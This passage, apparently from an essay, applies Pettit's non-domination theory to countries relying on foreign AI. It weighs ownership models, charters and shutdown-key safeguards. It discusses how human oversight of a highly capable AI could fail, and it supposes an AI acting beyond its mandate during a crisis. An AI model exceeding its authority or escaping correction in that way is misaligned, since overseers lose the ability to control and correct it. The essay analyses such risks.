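The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free only if their options are open and no one has the power to close them. He developed this account of freedom as "anti-power" in 1996 and renamed it "freedom as non-domination" a year later. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes his test, which holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices the other could otherwise make. An enslaved person with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never gives an order,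 because the master could give one at any moment.

Power changes behaviour even when it isn't used. An enslaved person is likely to guess what the master wants and do it. A government whose hospitals ran on a foreign AI might likewise avoid criticising the owner or the owner's country without being threatened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Republicanism* (2003) describes the underlying condition as depending on other people's decisions with "no come-back".

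Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the older view can explain this without a new concept of freedom. If the master would punish disobedience, the enslaved person can't do certain things without suffering for it, which is already a loss of negative liberty. On their account, unused power matters to the extent that it makes interference likely, so a master who would never interfere takes away very little freedom.

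Over a long period, the two views would often lead to similar advice. Suppose an owner has a 1 percent chance of imposing harsh terms each year. The chance that it does so at least once in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. A society planning to run on that AI for generations would have good reason to worry even if it cared only about actual interference. If the risk really were close to zero, Pettit would still object to the society's position, whereas Carter and Kramer would see little wrong with it.

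By Pettit's test, the June 2026 order also put foreigners and Americans in different positions. The Commerce Department could not act entirely with impunity, because Congress questioned it and an American customer sued. Americans had some control, through votes and courts, over the people who could cut off access, while foreign customers had hardly any. This fits Pettit's idea of domination better than "colonialism", because the order harmed customers in rich and poor countries alike and the US government was not trying to rule them.

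The probability of interference is more useful for deciding how much a country should spend on a fallback, because it lets a government compare the risk with the cost. Pettit better explains what would be wrong with depending on a benevolent owner. Even after decades without interference, a government might still be unable to prevent it.

### Rules the owner can't change, and AI that makes the decisions

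An owner might give up its discretion by building an AI whose rules it couldn't alter. The owner then couldn't raise prices during an election or favour one customer's religion. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that government by algorithm could reduce domination under the right conditions. They argue that an algorithm has no will of its own and that it removes officials' discretion, along with the effects of their moods and hunger. They add that people must be able to challenge its decisions, or it may carry out its creators' wishes.

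That argument is strongest for a fixed program that calculates pensions. It is much weaker for an AI that interprets its rules, plans ahead and acts on its own conclusions, because that AI would have the kind of discretion officials now have. If no human could change its rules or stop it, the AI itself would be the controller.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* compares such an AI to a central bank. Legislators let a central bank set interest rates on its own, but they can question its governor, judge inflation for themselves, replace its leaders and rewrite its mandate. If one of these checks fails, the others can still work. With an AI far more capable than its overseers, several checks could fail together, because each depends on people being able to judge the AI's actions independently. Officials who couldn't follow its reasoning would also struggle to tell whether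 its results were good or whether to use their right to overrule it.

The paper distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better research tools might solve enough of the first problem that much of the pessimism about oversight would no longer apply. People might also judge the AI by its record, as they judge a doctor whose training they lack, but an AI that shaped the whole economy could influence the figures people used to judge it.

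Pettit developed his theory of freedom for people of roughly equal ability, and the paper acknowledges that extending it to superintelligent AI would require new theory. But a society that can neither understand nor stop an AI system cannot correct the system's mistakes, and this practical problem exists under any theory of freedom.

Bostrom explains that a badly run state today may lose people and business to its neighbours, or copy a neighbour that does better. A world with a single controller, which he calls a singleton, would have no neighbours, and he thinks surveillance and other technology might make a bad one last for ever. A singleton would also have advantages, such as preventing arms races that separate states can't stop. Someone who thinks those races are likely to end in catastrophe could reasonably accept more dependence than Kwet or Escobar would.

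"Colonialism" would be an odd word for rule by an AI that treated every society alike, including the one that built it, because no foreign country would be ruling. The word would fit better if the AI answered to nobody but still favoured the language, interests or citizens of the country that built it.

### What each safeguard would change

Safeguards change different parts of the relationship between users and a controller, so combining them gives more protection than relying on one.

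| Safeguard | What it would change | What it would leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second provider | The society's fallback, and so the terms it can get | Both providers may answer to the same government |
| A locally held copy | The owner's power to withdraw the service | The need for chips and updates, and any flaws in the model |
| Shared ownership | Who votes and who receives the profits | The host country's power to restrict exports |
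| A binding charter | What the controller may lawfully do, or is able to do | The need for somebody to enforce and amend it |

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different AI-producing countries, together with an open-weight model that a state can run itself. A second supplier also protects customers if the first goes bankrupt, which Woodward and Rogoyski consider possible because the leading AI companies have borrowed far ahead of their earnings. In the bargaining illustration, raising the value of the fallback from 40 to 85 lowers the price by 22.5. A society could spend up to that much each year on maintaining the better fallback without being worse off, even if its supplier never cut it off.

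They estimate that computing for a government's most important services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. Five countries sharing a $100 million system would pay $20 million each, but would have to agree on who got priority in an emergency, when all five might need it at once.

The most detailed proposal for shared ownership is Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In Bostrom's model, one or more companies would develop AGI under a government's safety rules, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" in a purer form, and doesn't claim great confidence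 in it.

Bostrom compares an AGI project owned by shareholders worldwide with one owned by the US government, which would exclude about 96 percent of the world's population. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, the government project would score about 0.96. Worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal but still extremely unequal. Bostrom concedes that each person in a poor country would have very little influence. Governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

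Shareholders might receive a share of the profits but have little voting power. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000, so a founder with a million 1,000-vote shares would have as many votes as investors with a billion one-vote shares. Even a shareholder with many votes couldn't override the host government, which in this model keeps the power to restrict exports. For example, a foreign fund that held Anthropic shares in June 2026 would have lost access to Fable 5 even though it kept its shares.

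The critics covered in *open global investment comparisons and critique* doubt that even the United States could credibly promise to respect foreign investors' property. Bostrom replies that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust it. That demand is some evidence that investors expect to be paid, but a country whose hospitals rely on the AI needs a promise that service will continue, and demand for bonds is little evidence that such a promise would be kept.

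Bostrom also describes a technical measure that would give other countries more power. Each participating country would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the AI's data centres, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. With 30 countries and a minimum of 11 messages, any 20 countries could stop the system by withholding their messages, but 19 could not. But they would be shutting down their own AI as well. The threat would be taken seriously only if the owner believed these countries could manage without the system for longer than the owner could, so this safeguard works best for countries that already have a fallback.

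Governments could instead own an AI project jointly. Intelsat, which built an international satellite network in the 1960s and 1970s, gave member countries votes roughly in proportion to how much they invested and how much they used the system. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a similar body with a monopoly on developing AGI and checks to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Members would have real influence over the project, but its monopoly would leave them without a second provider. Bostrom doubts that the United States and China would currently give up their own projects for a joint one.

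A charter could limit what a controller does without changing who owns the AI. For today's companies, the charter might be a treaty of the kind Woodward and Rogoyski want, with published criteria for restricting access, advance consultation, and remedies for users who lose service. Such a treaty would have helped in June 2026 if the US government had kept to it. The history of GPS suggests that allies would still want an alternative.

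If the AI governed, the charter would also have to stop its powers from growing. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes two ways this could happen. Legislatures that saw the AI do well in one area could lawfully put it in charge of others. The AI might also act beyond its mandate during a pandemic or a financial crash, and if that worked, legislatures would probably approve its actions afterwards. Independent courts could enforce the limits, and several AIs could check one another's work, provided they didn't all share the same flaws.

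Somebody must also be able to amend the charter, or any mistakes in it will be permanent. If the owner can amend it, the charter gives little protection against the owner. The societies that use the AI could instead amend it jointly, by a large majority vote, but they would still need working alternatives in case the owner ignored the result.
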